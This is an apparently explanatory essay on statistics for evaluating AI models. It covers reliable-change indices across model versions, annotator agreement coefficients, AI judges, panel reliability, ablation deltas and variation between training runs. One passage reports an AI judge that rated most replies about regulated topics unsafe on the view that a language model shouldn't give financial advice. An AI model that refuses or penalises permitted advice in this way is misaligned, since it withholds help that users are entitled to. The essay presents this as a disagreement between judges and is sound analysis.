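S_diff = √(S_old² + S_new²)

S = s√(1 − r)

Here p̂ is the item's observed pass rate. For each version, s is the standard deviation of the pass rates across items, and r is their reliability, which Cacioli estimated by comparing random halves of the attempts. An RCI above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

Cacioli gave 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to two pairs of small models, ten times per model. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. Results changed reliably on 21% of the full set of questions between the Llama versions and on 28% between the Qwen versions, with gains only slightly more common than losses.

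The index is less strict than the word "reliable" suggests. For the Llama pair, S_diff was 0.085, so any change above 0.167 counted as reliable. With ten attempts, a change of two passes is enough. If a question has a success probability of 0.5 under both versions, the two pass counts will differ by at least two about half the time by chance.

This happens because S_diff is a single figure for all questions. The models always passed or always failed more than half of the questions, and these have no visible noise, so they lower S_diff. For a question with p = 0.5, the correct standard error of the difference is 0.22. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* (Chalmers and Campbell, 2025) describes the same weakness in psychology, where a constant error term flags too many unchanged people in the middle of the scale and too few changed people at the ends. The calculation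 for p = 0.5 shows that the single-figure method is not cautious, at least in the middle of the scale. Cacioli reports that separate error terms for different levels of difficulty flagged even more questions, and takes this as a sign that the method is cautious.

Many of the changes are nevertheless real. Cacioli counts 426 Llama questions as changed, and half of them moved by five or more passes out of ten. Only about 83 questions would move that much by chance, even if all 2,000 had a constant success probability of 0.5.

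### Two sets of figures for Llama

The figure of 426 conflicts with another result in the same paper. Cacioli reports that 11.0% of all 2,000 questions improved and 10.3% deteriorated, or 220 and 206 questions. The paper then excludes 1,048 questions that were stuck at zero or ten passes, and reports that 321 of the remaining 952 improved and 270 deteriorated. That makes 591 changed questions in the subset, which is impossible if only 426 changed in the full set.

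The larger number fits the stated formula better. According to the paper, 56.4% of the 952 questions (about 537) changed by at least 0.2, and all of these should exceed the cut-off of 0.167. But the paper's effect sizes, its overall rate of change and, apparently, its permutation test are based on 426. Until somebody recalculates the results from the released data, the safest conclusion is that gains and losses were both common, but their exact numbers are too uncertain to rely on. The Qwen counts are the same in both places, with 306 questions improved and 254 deteriorated.

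Single attempts at temperature zero flagged 329 items as changed, of which 83 (25%) were unchanged according to the RCI. Those 83 are about 5% of all unchanged items. Another error in Cacioli, which Xu and Wu repeat, is the claim that 25% of unchanged items were falsely flagged.

### Did items change, or did gains outnumber losses?

Cacioli also used a permutation null, but it seems to test something different from Xu and Wu's. Xu and Wu reshuffled the individual attempts within each question. Cacioli's "block-level" permutations appear to have kept each version's ten attempts together and swapped only the labels "old" and "new". When the labels are swapped, a question that went from two passes to nine goes from nine to two, so it still counts as changed, but in the opposite direction.

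The reported cut-offs support this reading. If each of the 560 changed Qwen questions has an even chance of counting as a gain, the number of gains will be below about 299 in 95% of cases, which matches the paper's cut-off. The same calculation for the 426 changed Llama questions gives about 230, and the paper reports 229.

The difference between the two nulls matters most when gains and losses balance. Suppose 50 items go from never passing to always passing, and another 50 do the reverse. Under Xu and Wu's null, all 100 changes would be far beyond luck. Under Cacioli's null, a typical round would produce about 50 gains and 50 losses, so the real result would look like chance. Cacioli's null tests whether gains and losses are equally common, which is again a question about the average.

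Cacioli found that Qwen's 254 losses did not exceed the cut-off of 299, and writes that label swaps could have produced that many. The test does not show whether the losses were only noise. For Llama, the paper reports that gains and losses both exceeded the cut-off. That is impossible if the counts are consistent, because label swaps keep the total fixed, so more gains always mean fewer losses. With the smaller counts of 220 and 206, neither would exceed the cut-off.

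### Regression to the mean, floors and ceilings

Cacioli found that performance mostly improved on hard questions and mostly got worse on easy ones. Among the questions where Llama's old pass rate was 0.2 or less, performance improved on 163 and deteriorated on none. Among those where it was 0.8 or more, performance deteriorated on 105 and improved on none. There are simpler explanations for this pattern than the new version having become better at hard questions and worse at easy ones.

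One is the limited scale. A question with no passes can't get worse, and one with ten out of ten can't get better.

Another effect is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts how Francis Galton noticed it over a century ago in the heights of parents and children. If a model has a 0.5 probability of passing a question and happens to pass eight times out of ten, we should expect the same model to pass five of the next ten attempts. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) has to allow for both effects in students' marks, because the maximum mark compresses high scores and a lucky midterm tends to be followed by a lower final.

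Regression to the mean doesn't require luck. If two versions have somewhat different strengths, the questions on which the old one did best will include many on which the new one is merely good. The pattern also works in reverse, so if the questions are sorted by the new version's results, scores on the top ones will mostly have improved.

Medical researchers deal with this by looking at a period without treatment or at an untreated control group. An evaluator can similarly run the old version a second time and see how far its best and worst items move. An evaluator can also use half of the old version's attempts to sort the items and the other half to measure their starting scores, which removes the part of the change due to luck.

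Cacioli argues that regression to the mean can't fully explain the changes because it should affect all subjects alike, whereas Llama's scores fell in physics and Qwen's in law. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because if Llama 3 was unusually strong in physics, more of its physics questions would have started near the maximum score and had more room to drop.

Sheng and Lu provide separate evidence on whether negative flips are simply shaky answers that the old version happened to get right. If they are, the old version should have been less confident about them. Sheng and Lu picked pairs of items that the old version had answered correctly, one that flipped and one that didn't. On MMLU-Pro, the old version had been less confident about the flipped item in 74–84% of pairs, depending on the update. On HumanEval, the range was 44–64%, close to the 50% expected by chance. So shaky answers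 explain many of the flips on multiple-choice questions but few of those in programming.

These objections mostly don't apply to Xu and Wu's main result, because they didn't sort items by old score before testing them, and 50 attempts leave little room for luck. But their result doesn't show that having both gains and losses is a defect specific to these upgrades, since any two models with different strengths would show both.

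### When the average change is enough

If the company must use one version for all requests and every failure does about the same harm, only the total number of failures matters, so the net result is enough. With 10,000 requests a month, a gain of two points means 200 more successes a month. The company still has to check that the gain isn't noise, which it can do with paired standard errors or a test by Kübler and colleagues.

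That test uses only the items that flipped. If the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of negative flips should behave like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Kübler and colleagues applied the test to two ways of saving memory by storing some of Llama 3.1 8B's numbers in 8 bits. One flipped 8.7% of items with no net loss, while the other flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points (p ≈ 0.00002). Earlier researchers had suggested treating a flip rate of 5% or more as a warning sign, which would have flagged both. Kübler and colleagues are right that the net change is a better guide to whether a model has become less accurate overall.

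The average isn't enough to judge an upgrade if losing a success does more harm than gaining one does good. This is common, because customers have already built their work around what the old version does well. In the last of the three patterns at the start, the company can expect to gain 12 successes and lose 8. The upgrade is worthwhile only if the harm from each lost success is less than 1.5 times the benefit of each new one, and the company can't work this out from the net gain of four alone.

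If the company can keep both versions, it might send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested this by rerouting the 10% of items with the highest estimated risk of a negative flip. Rerouting recovered some lost answers but also gave up some of the new version's gains. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net benefit, of 1.8 points, and they had chosen the risk signal after seeing the results.

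## What agreement between annotators shows about labels and judges

A reply to an unhappy customer has no single correct wording, so someone has to read it and decide whether it is acceptable. Evaluators often ask several people, called *annotators*, to label the same replies, then publish a number for how well they agree. They also use such numbers to decide whether an AI model can take over the grading. Agreement is an average over the labelled items, so a high value doesn't show which labels are sound. It can also be high when all the annotators are wrong.

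### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

*Percent agreement*, P_o, is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Two people who nearly always say "yes" will agree often even if they don't read the items, so most researchers also report a coefficient that allows for chance. The best known is *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_e is the agreement we would expect if each annotator assigned labels at random but kept their own overall share of each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

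*Krippendorff's alpha* uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often two labels on the same item differ, and D_e is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the study differ. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. For ratings on a scale, it can give large differences more weight than small ones.

For two annotators who label every item, alpha and kappa are close but not identical, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, calls them equivalent. They differ because kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies and alpha pools them. If one annotator says yes to 70 of 100 items, and the other says yes to 50 of those 70 and to nothing else, kappa is 0.60 and alpha is 0.59.

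### The same agreement with different coefficients

Suppose two annotators label 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable and disagree on ten. Each annotator accepts five replies that the other rejects.

| Set of replies | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly acceptable | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

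In the mostly acceptable set, each annotator says yes 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. In the balanced set, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 0.4/0.5, or 0.80. Alpha is almost the same as kappa, at 0.45 and 0.80.

If both annotators say yes to a share q of the items and disagree on a share d, the formula simplifies to

κ = 1 − d / (2q(1 − q))

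The denominator shrinks as one label becomes more common, so the same number of disagreements lowers kappa more. When q is 0.95 and agreement is 90%, kappa is −0.05. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect of *prevalence* (how common each label is) as a paradox in *High agreement but low kappa* (1990).

The company has the strongest reason to correct for chance if it wants to find the unacceptable replies. In the mostly acceptable set, when one annotator labels a reply unacceptable, the other agrees only half the time (5 of 10). In the balanced set, the other agrees 90% of the time (45 of 50). Unlike percent agreement, kappa reflects this difference.

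The argument against kappa is that annotators don't choose labels at random. If 90% of the replies really are acceptable, careful annotators will say yes about 90% of the time, and kappa treats most of their agreement as agreement that chance could have produced. Kappa also makes studies hard to compare, because the same two people with the same error rates will get a lower kappa on a set with fewer unacceptable replies.

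Both arguments apply to an experiment in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), in which six AI judges assessed 300 chatbot replies to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, first in English and then in five translations. Command-A's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time but had an alpha of only 0.09, while Claude Haiku 4.5's matched only 80% of the time but had an alpha of 0.58. The researchers conclude that raw agreement can greatly overstate a judge's consistency.

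Command-A's two figures together imply that only about 1% of its verdicts were the rarer one. That is too few to tell whether Command-A would recognise an unsafe reply consistently, but it isn't evidence that Command-A would fail to. For replies like these, a company that only needs the same verdict in every language should prefer Command-A to Haiku, despite Command-A's lower alpha.

Some researchers use *Gwet's AC1*, which for two labels replaces kappa's P_e with 2q(1 − q). This term is smaller when one label dominates, so AC1 is 0.88 for the mostly acceptable set and 0.80 for the balanced one, the reverse of kappa's order. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a document fully resolved a search query, and they said yes only 11.8% of the time. Kappa for these answers was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85, although both values correspond to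 raw agreement of about 88%.

Neither coefficient is the "true" level of agreement. An evaluator can avoid most of the confusion by publishing the counts in the table, or at least the raw agreement and the share of each label alongside the coefficient.

### One coefficient for two patterns of disagreement

Even with balanced labels, an agreement coefficient doesn't show where the disagreement is. Suppose ten annotators label two sets of 100 replies, and yes and no are equally common overall in each set. In the first set, every reply has one dissenter. In the second, the annotators are unanimous on 64 replies and evenly split on the other 36. Both sets can have the same coefficient.

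| Votes on a reply | Mild disagreement everywhere | Sharp disagreement on some |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 replies | 64 replies |
| 9 to 1 | 100 replies | 0 replies |
| 5 to 5 | 0 replies | 36 replies |
| Average agreement between two annotators | 80% | 80% |
| Alpha | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the annotators disagree mildly on every reply, the company can use the majority label for all of them. If they disagree sharply on some replies, 36 have no majority label and somebody needs to review them. The company couldn't tell these patterns apart if only two of the ten annotators had labelled each reply, because it would expect about 80 matching pairs either way. A pass rate based on one attempt per item has the same limitation.

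### From consistent annotators to a correct label

A high agreement coefficient does not guarantee that the annotators are consistent, that their labels are generally correct, or that the label on one particular item is correct, although people read it as evidence for these claims. Consistent annotators can give incorrect labels, and a set of labels that is generally correct can still include wrong ones.

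A high agreement coefficient doesn't guarantee that annotators would agree as closely if they worked alone. For SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, experts rated the summaries in two rounds and saw one another's first scores during the second. Their alpha was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, according to *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026). Seeing these scores may have helped the experts notice real mistakes, but some may just have moved their ratings towards their colleagues'. New experts rating alone might again reach only 0.41.

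Consistent annotators can also share an error. Suppose their instructions are to count a spreadsheet as repaired if it opens without an error message. If some of the spreadsheets open normally but add up the wrong column, annotators who follow the rule will all label them as repaired, and kappa will still be 1. Adding more annotators with the same instructions would only make the wrong labels look better supported. Answer keys can contain this kind of mistake too.

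Finally, agreement can be poor evidence about a particular label even when most labels are correct. Suppose 80 of 100 items are easy and both annotators always get them right. The other 20 are misleading, and each annotator has an independent 50% chance of being right. The annotators should agree on 90 items and be right on 85 of those, so a matching label is correct 94% of the time. On a misleading item, however, two matching labels are as likely to be wrong as right. If each annotator instead had an independent 90% chance of being right on every item, a matching label would be correct 99% of the time on any item.

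### Items with more than one reasonable label

Low agreement isn't always a sign of bad labels, because an item may have more than one reasonable rating under the instructions. This is called *rating indeterminacy*. For example, a reply may be polite and accurate but leave out a detail that only some customers would want, so both "acceptable" and "not acceptable" are defensible.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues study how tests of AI judges are affected when an item has more than one reasonable rating. They distinguish *forced choice*, in which an annotator must pick one rating, from a *response set*, which contains every rating the annotator considers reasonable.

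Suppose 60 of 100 replies are clear and 40 could reasonably go either way. People who have to choose one label usually call the borderline replies "acceptable", so that is the majority label on all 40. One AI judge gets all 60 clear replies right but labels the borderline ones "not acceptable", so it matches the majority on 60% of the replies. A second judge gets 15 of the clear replies wrong but labels the borderline ones "acceptable", so it matches on 85%. The company would pick the second judge if it used forced choice, but response sets, which record every label people consider reasonable, would show that the first judge never gave an unreasonable label and the second gave 15.

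Evaluators can build some of this into an ordinary questionnaire. Schmidt and colleagues allowed the answer "either" on two of their four questions and gave it half a grade.

Judges may also interpret the question differently. The six judges in the experiment by Vishnubhotla and colleagues had an alpha of −0.04 for safety on the English replies about regulated topics, compared with 0.60 on replies to requests about violence, crime and similar topics. Haiku rated most of the replies about regulated topics unsafe, and its explanation was that a language model shouldn't give such advice. A chatbot would therefore get a much lower safety score from Haiku than from most of the other judges. More careful reading wouldn't fix this disagreement, so the remedy is to decide whether a chatbot may give financial advice at all and to put that in the instructions.

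James recommends that researchers keep the full distribution of labels when a task is subjective, instead of assigning each item one correct label. This is sensible, but some disagreement comes from careless annotators, and a forced choice can't distinguish a careless "no" from a defensible one. Response sets make the two easier to tell apart, because a careless "no" on a clearly acceptable reply will be outside everyone else's set.

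### Why a panel can be reliable when one annotator is not

Suppose a rating is the sum of two parts: the value that endlessly many similar annotators would give the item on average, and a personal deviation. The *reliability* of a single rating, R_1, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items in that long-run average. If the deviations are independent, averaging k ratings divides their variance by k but leaves the differences between items unchanged. The reliability of the average is therefore

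R_k = k·R_1 / (1 + (k − 1)·R_1)

This is the *Spearman–Brown formula*. It also gives the correlation we would expect between the averages of two separate panels of k annotators.

Schmidt and colleagues had 46 paid contractors grade 2,268 documents from 0 to 4 for how well they answered a search query. Alpha for one annotator's grade was 0.571, below the level Krippendorff considers reliable. But at least three people graded each document, and the researchers averaged their grades. The formula gives 0.80 for R_1 = 0.571 and k = 3. This is consistent with the 0.802 that Schmidt and colleagues report for the panel averages, using the *intraclass correlation*, a standard measure of R_k. They would have needed seven annotators per document to reach 0.90.

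The figure of 0.80 still describes the whole set of documents. It means about 20% of the variance in the panel averages is noise, so the average for one document is typically off by about 0.45 standard deviations (the square root of 0.2). That is accurate enough to compare search engines over hundreds of documents, but not to decide which of two documents with similar grades is better.

The formula also assumes that the deviations are independent. If all three annotators overrate long documents, the average will overrate them just as much, and the shared error will raise the reliability because it looks like a real difference between documents.

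Averaging can also make a comparison between an AI judge and people unfair. In the same study, an AI judge agreed with a human annotator on whether a document was useful 78% of the time, compared with 74% for a second human. But on two of the three benchmarks, the judge's score combined about 21 readings of each document, while the human read it once. A fairer comparison is with another panel. The judge's score correlated at 0.79 with the panel averages, and a second panel would have reached an estimated 0.77. This is strong evidence that the AI scores can stand in for such a panel on average, but not that they are right about each document.

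### One judge and two panels

How well an AI judge agrees with people also depends on which people did the rating. In SummEval, 16 systems each summarized the same 100 news articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In November 2026, Narayanan had Qwen2.5 models rate the same summaries and compared the models' scores with the experts' average and with the crowdworkers' average.

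The largest model's ratings had a correlation of between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A company would probably use the model as a judge if it validated it against the experts, but would reject it if it validated it against the crowdworkers.

The ratings of one crowdworker had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the crowdworkers' disagreement with the experts. For coherence, the panel averages had a reliability of 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. The correlation between these averages was 0.04, when it should have been about 0.81 (the square root of 0.79 × 0.83) if both panels had measured the same thing. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge wasn't the problem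 either. Increasing the judge's size 64-fold raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but made almost no difference with the crowdworkers.

Narayanan then calculated how much of the variation in ratings depended on which system had written the summary. For the experts it was 18–34%. For the crowdworkers it was about 1%, which is what chance alone would produce. Although the crowdworkers' ratings were consistent, they were useless for ranking the 16 systems, which is the benchmark's purpose. This check takes little effort, and it found a problem that can't be seen in reliability figures.

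It is less clear what the crowdworkers were responding to. Narayanan says that their ratings vary mainly by source article, but the source article explains only 11–16% of the variation, and chance would produce about 6%. The ratings have a reliability of 0.83, so most of what the crowdworkers agreed on must concern individual summaries. Their ratings might have been attached to the wrong summaries of the same article. This would not affect their agreement with one another, so Narayanan's checks on the data would not detect it. SummEval had already found a correlation near zero between the panels, so the mix-up would have to be in the original data.

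The panels followed different procedures, and only the experts saw their colleagues' scores, so the result doesn't show that expertise made the difference. Whatever the cause, anyone reporting an agreement figure should name the panel. We don't know how often two reliable panels differ this much. Narayanan looked at 13 datasets and found only SummEval suitable for the full comparison, because most publishers merge the ratings or use a single group of annotators.

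### Single responses and model averages

Evaluators often validate AI judges on averages for whole models, which can make the judges look better than they are at rating single responses. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 25 models' responses to everyday requests. The study had 151 people and three AI judges rate the same 300 responses for five traits, including guardedness (how cautious the model is) and deference.

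On single responses, the correlation between the human and AI ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each model, the correlations ranged from 0.38 for deference to 0.78 for guardedness. Robinson's census correlations also grew when he compared areas instead of individuals.

Part of the reason is noise in the human ratings. Each response had about three ratings, and each model about 36. If the average human rating has reliability R, even a perfect judge can only reach a correlation of about √R with it. For single responses, R was 0.43 for guardedness, so the limit was about 0.66 and the judges' correlation of 0.60 was close to it. For deference, the limit was about 0.45 but the judges reached only 0.14, so noise in the human ratings can't fully explain their low correlation.

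A developer can reasonably use these judges to find which of 25 models is most guarded, but blocking individual responses requires the figures for single responses, which are poor for deference. Using more judges would help only if their errors differed. If every judge confuses length with verbosity, their average will too. Across the models, the AI ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

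### Estimating whether a panel of AI judges is wrong about one item

Many evaluators have several AI judges vote and treat a large majority as a sign that the verdict is reliable. Ba, Mancenido and Pan tried to improve on this in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (October 2026) with a risk score for each item that doesn't require correct labels.

Their method, called SCUR, applies when judges choose between two answers, A and B. It starts from the probability that each judge gives to A, and fits

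log(p / (1 − p)) = a_j·q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise

Here q_i is how strongly the panel as a whole favours A on item i, a_j is how closely judge j follows the panel, and b_j is the judge's general preference for A. The terms δ_c and κ_jc (not Cohen's kappa) describe how a change in conditions, such as swapping the order of the answers, shifts the whole panel and judge j in particular. The method then predicts each judge's view of an item from the other judges' views and calculates three warning signs:

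1. **Uncertainty:** the average predicted probability is close to 50%.
2. **Mismatch:** judges are unsure, or their own probabilities differ from what the other judges' answers predict.
3. **Sensitivity:** the preference would shift a lot if the conditions changed.

SCUR turns each sign into a percentile z among other unlabelled items and combines them:

risk = 1 − [(1 − z_1)(1 − z_2)(1 − z_3)]^(1/3)

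If the judges saw each item under only one set of conditions, it leaves out the third sign and takes a square root.

Ba and colleagues tested the score on five benchmarks by accepting only the lowest-risk half of the items. The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong. *Predictive entropy* is a simpler score based only on how close the judges' average probability is to 50%.

| Benchmark | Judges | All items | Safest half, SCUR | Safest half, predictive entropy |
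|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34% | 19.5% | 22.9% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 17 | 23% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37% | 23.8% | 29.0% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21% | 16.0% | 19.0% |

Ranking the items by risk with either score gives most of the benefit, and SCUR improves modestly on the simpler score. The improvement is negligible on HaluEval. On LLMEval² it is less than one error per test, because each test had only 40 items.

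SCUR's clearer advantage is on items where the judges agree. Ba and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts that had identical votes from the same judges, so counting votes could not separate them. SCUR gave the wrong verdict a higher risk than the right one 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. In one example from Chatbot Arena, all the judges preferred answer A, but the human label was B. SCUR gave this item a risk of 0.967 and flagged it for review.

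The example is less decisive than it looks, because labels in Chatbot Arena are people's preferences, and an item whose label contradicts a unanimous panel may have two reasonable answers. The high risk also came mainly from the sensitivity sign, which Ba and colleagues interpret as meaning that the verdict is unstable across conditions. But SCUR takes the average shifts δ_c and κ_jc from other items and calculates their effect on an item with this panel preference. It doesn't directly count how often the verdict on this item changed when the answers were swapped. The item's own results under the swapped order affect the score only through the estimate of q_i.

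The risk score only ranks items against one another, so a risk of 0.967 doesn't mean a 96.7% chance of error. To turn a score into a chance of error, an evaluator has to check verdicts with similar scores against labels they trust. The result is again an average for a group, like the pass rate for requests about macros, although the group is better chosen than "all items on which the judges agreed".

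## What the score drop from removing a component shows

Developers want to know what each part of a system contributes, because parts such as a panel of judges, a search tool or an extra stage of training cost money. To find out, they run an *ablation*. They remove the part, repeat the evaluation, and publish the change in the average score, called the *ablation delta*. A typical result is that removing search lowers the average score by 10 points.

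If item i has success probability p_i with the part and q_i without it, the delta is

mean of (p_i − q_i)

Each difference is the causal effect of the component on one item under this setup, provided nothing else changed between the two runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives examples of such changes: if the version with the tool also gets a different prompt, more room for text or extra retries, the difference includes their effects too.

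What a score drop shows also depends on what the developer removed. Taking a search tool away from an agent leaves the model unchanged, so the two conditions differ only in the tool. Leaving a step out of the training recipe produces a different model, so random variation in both training runs also affects the comparison. Interpretability researchers disable parts of a trained network, which can put the rest of the network in a state that never occurred during training.

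### Items that a component fixes and breaks

Suppose the company's assistant handles 60% of the 200 logged requests without a search tool and 70% with it, and always gives the same result on the same request. The tool might have fixed 20 requests and broken none. It might also have broken many requests and fixed even more:

| | Fixed | Broken | Pass either way | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
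| Fewest broken | 20 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| Most broken | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The tool broke at most 60 requests, or 30%, because a broken request fails with the tool and only 60 requests failed with it. In general, if the pass rate is A without the part and B with it, the share of broken items lies between max(0, A − B) and min(A, 1 − B).

If the assistant's results vary between attempts, the tool can worsen them on an even larger share of requests, because the loss on each can be very small.

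An evaluator can settle the question with item records, because they can run the assistant on the same request with and without the tool. A doctor can't make the equivalent comparison, since the same patient can't be both treated and untreated at the same time.

Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, did this for "skills", which are short written procedures that developers add to an agent's instructions. They tested three agents on 94 questions about financial documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks, each time without skills and with three different skill libraries. Over the 18 comparisons, the skills fixed 553 tasks and broke 324, and every library broke at least two tasks. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the financial questions:

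| Method used to write the skills | Fixed | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Tank and Nama's | 11 | 4 | +7 |
| OpenAI's | 12 | 7 | +5 |

The library that fixed the fewest questions had the best net result because it broke the fewest. A reader who saw only the two pass rates (72.3% and 80.9%) could work out only that this library broke at most 18 questions.

As with changes between model versions, some of the 324 broken tasks are probably noise, since each agent attempted each task only once per condition. In one comparison, a library fixed 45 spreadsheet tasks and broke 41, which is about what two runs of an inconsistent agent could produce without skills. All three libraries are also compared with the same single run without skills, so a task the agent passed by luck in that run may count as broken three times. This weakens one of Tank and Nama's explanations,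 that a skill's description can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never opens the skill. They count a task flipping the same way with several libraries as evidence for this, but a lucky pass in the shared run would have the same effect.

Whether a part helps on average also depends on how good the system already is. If the part fixes a share r of the failures and breaks a share s of the successes, the delta is

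(1 − A)·r − A·s

which is zero when r/s = A/(1 − A). At a pass rate of 60%, the part has to fix failures at 1.5 times the rate at which it breaks successes. At 90%, it has to do so at nine times the rate, because there are few failures left to fix. A component that once helped can therefore become harmful as the model improves, even if r and s stay the same. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a study of robot control, draws this break-even line for each of its tasks.

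### Variation between training runs

Now suppose the company trains its own model and wants to know whether a set of worked examples in the training data helps. It trains one model with the examples and one without. Each model is one of many that the same recipe could have produced, because training involves random starting values and a random order of the data. If σ is the standard deviation of the score between training runs, and the company trains k models per condition, the standard error of the delta is

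√(2σ²/k + SE²)

where SE is the paired standard error from the items and attempts. More items and attempts reduce SE but do nothing about σ. The company can ignore σ only if it wants to choose between these two finished models. If it wants to know whether to include the examples next time, it needs several training runs.

For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks comparing recipes for training models to reason in Greek before they retrained one model twice, changing only the random seed. The three versions scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. This range was larger than all the differences they had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions.

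The paper describes the variation between training runs as roughly twice the sampling error, which was plus or minus 3.4 points on its 1,000 items. This compares the range of scores across runs with a margin of error. If the 3.4 points are a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs is about two and a half times as large. But three runs are too few to estimate that standard deviation well, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The lowest score was also partly due to formatting, since that model left out the requested answer line on 41% of the items, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

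With σ at 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would need about 11 training runs per recipe to detect a true difference of 6.3 points 90% of the time, and about 40 runs for a difference of 3.2 points. They could still detect one effect, a difference of 6.9 points between two types of recipe, because they estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

Noise between runs also makes it hard to show that something has no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model on examples selected for their structure and another on the same number of random examples. The models scored 69.5% and 69.0%, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that selection has no effect. With one run each and a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, the standard error of this difference is at least 6.2 points, so selection could easily raise or lower the score by several points.

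The variation can be far larger when the training is meant to teach one particular action. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a computer-use agent to correct specific mistakes, such as failing to click the filter for remote work on a job site. They then measured how often the agent took the right action on screens it hadn't trained on. Five training runs for the filter gave 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. The mean is 53%, but no run was near it. Ten runs suggest two groups, one around 80% and one around 9%. Sahu and Pandey now retract an earlier draft's claim that training couldn't fix this mistake, which followed 14 trials with no successes.

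Sahu and Pandey then considered how often this much variation would mislead other researchers. A published method had gained 7.7 points on AndroidWorld, a test of using phone apps (the match with the range above is a coincidence). If the standard deviation between runs is about 30 points, as it was for clicks like the one on the filter, a single-run comparison would show a true gain of this size as a loss 33–44% of the time.

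The estimate depends heavily on σ. If the scores follow a bell curve and each condition has one training run, the chance of the wrong sign for a true gain of 7.7 points is:

| Standard deviation between runs | Source of the figure | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 points | Greek reasoning models | 11% |
| 6 points | Teaching the agent to stop when it has finished | 18% |
| 30 points | Teaching the agent to click in the right place | 43% |

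The coin flip is therefore realistic for training that sometimes fails completely on a single narrow skill. A benchmark with many different tasks probably varies less, because a failure on one skill affects only some of the tasks. Sahu and Pandey didn't rerun the AndroidWorld experiment, so its true σ is unknown.

Changing only the seed can also miss much of the variation. Sahu and Pandey combined three separately collected sets of training data with eight seeds. For the filter, the choice of data accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for about 10%. Much of the rest was variation between runs that neither explained. To learn whether a recipe works in general, an evaluator should therefore collect new data for some of the runs.

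Many published ablations still rely on one training run per condition. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of image recognition, says its own tables do, and advises readers to treat small differences as ties. Retraining with three seeds showed a standard deviation that averaged 28% of the score. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study that ran the same training code 693 times. That study estimated that a check with a single seed would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

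### Importance on one input and on average

Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Each layer of a language model contains *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier words, and an *MLP block*, whose thousands of neurons process the result. A *circuit* is a small set of these components, with the connections between them, that researchers think produces a behaviour.

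A model should complete the sentence "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Anna passed the salt to" with "Tom". To measure how much a connection inside the model matters for this completion, researchers run the model on an altered sentence and record the signal that passes through the connection. They then insert this signal into a run on the original sentence and measure how much the model's preference for "Tom" changes. This change is the connection's importance *for this input*. Its average importance is the mean over many such sentences, and researchers usually build a circuit from the connections with the highest averages.

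Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on each input. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half the mean effect. They conclude that importance is a "volatile random variable rather than a fixed property".

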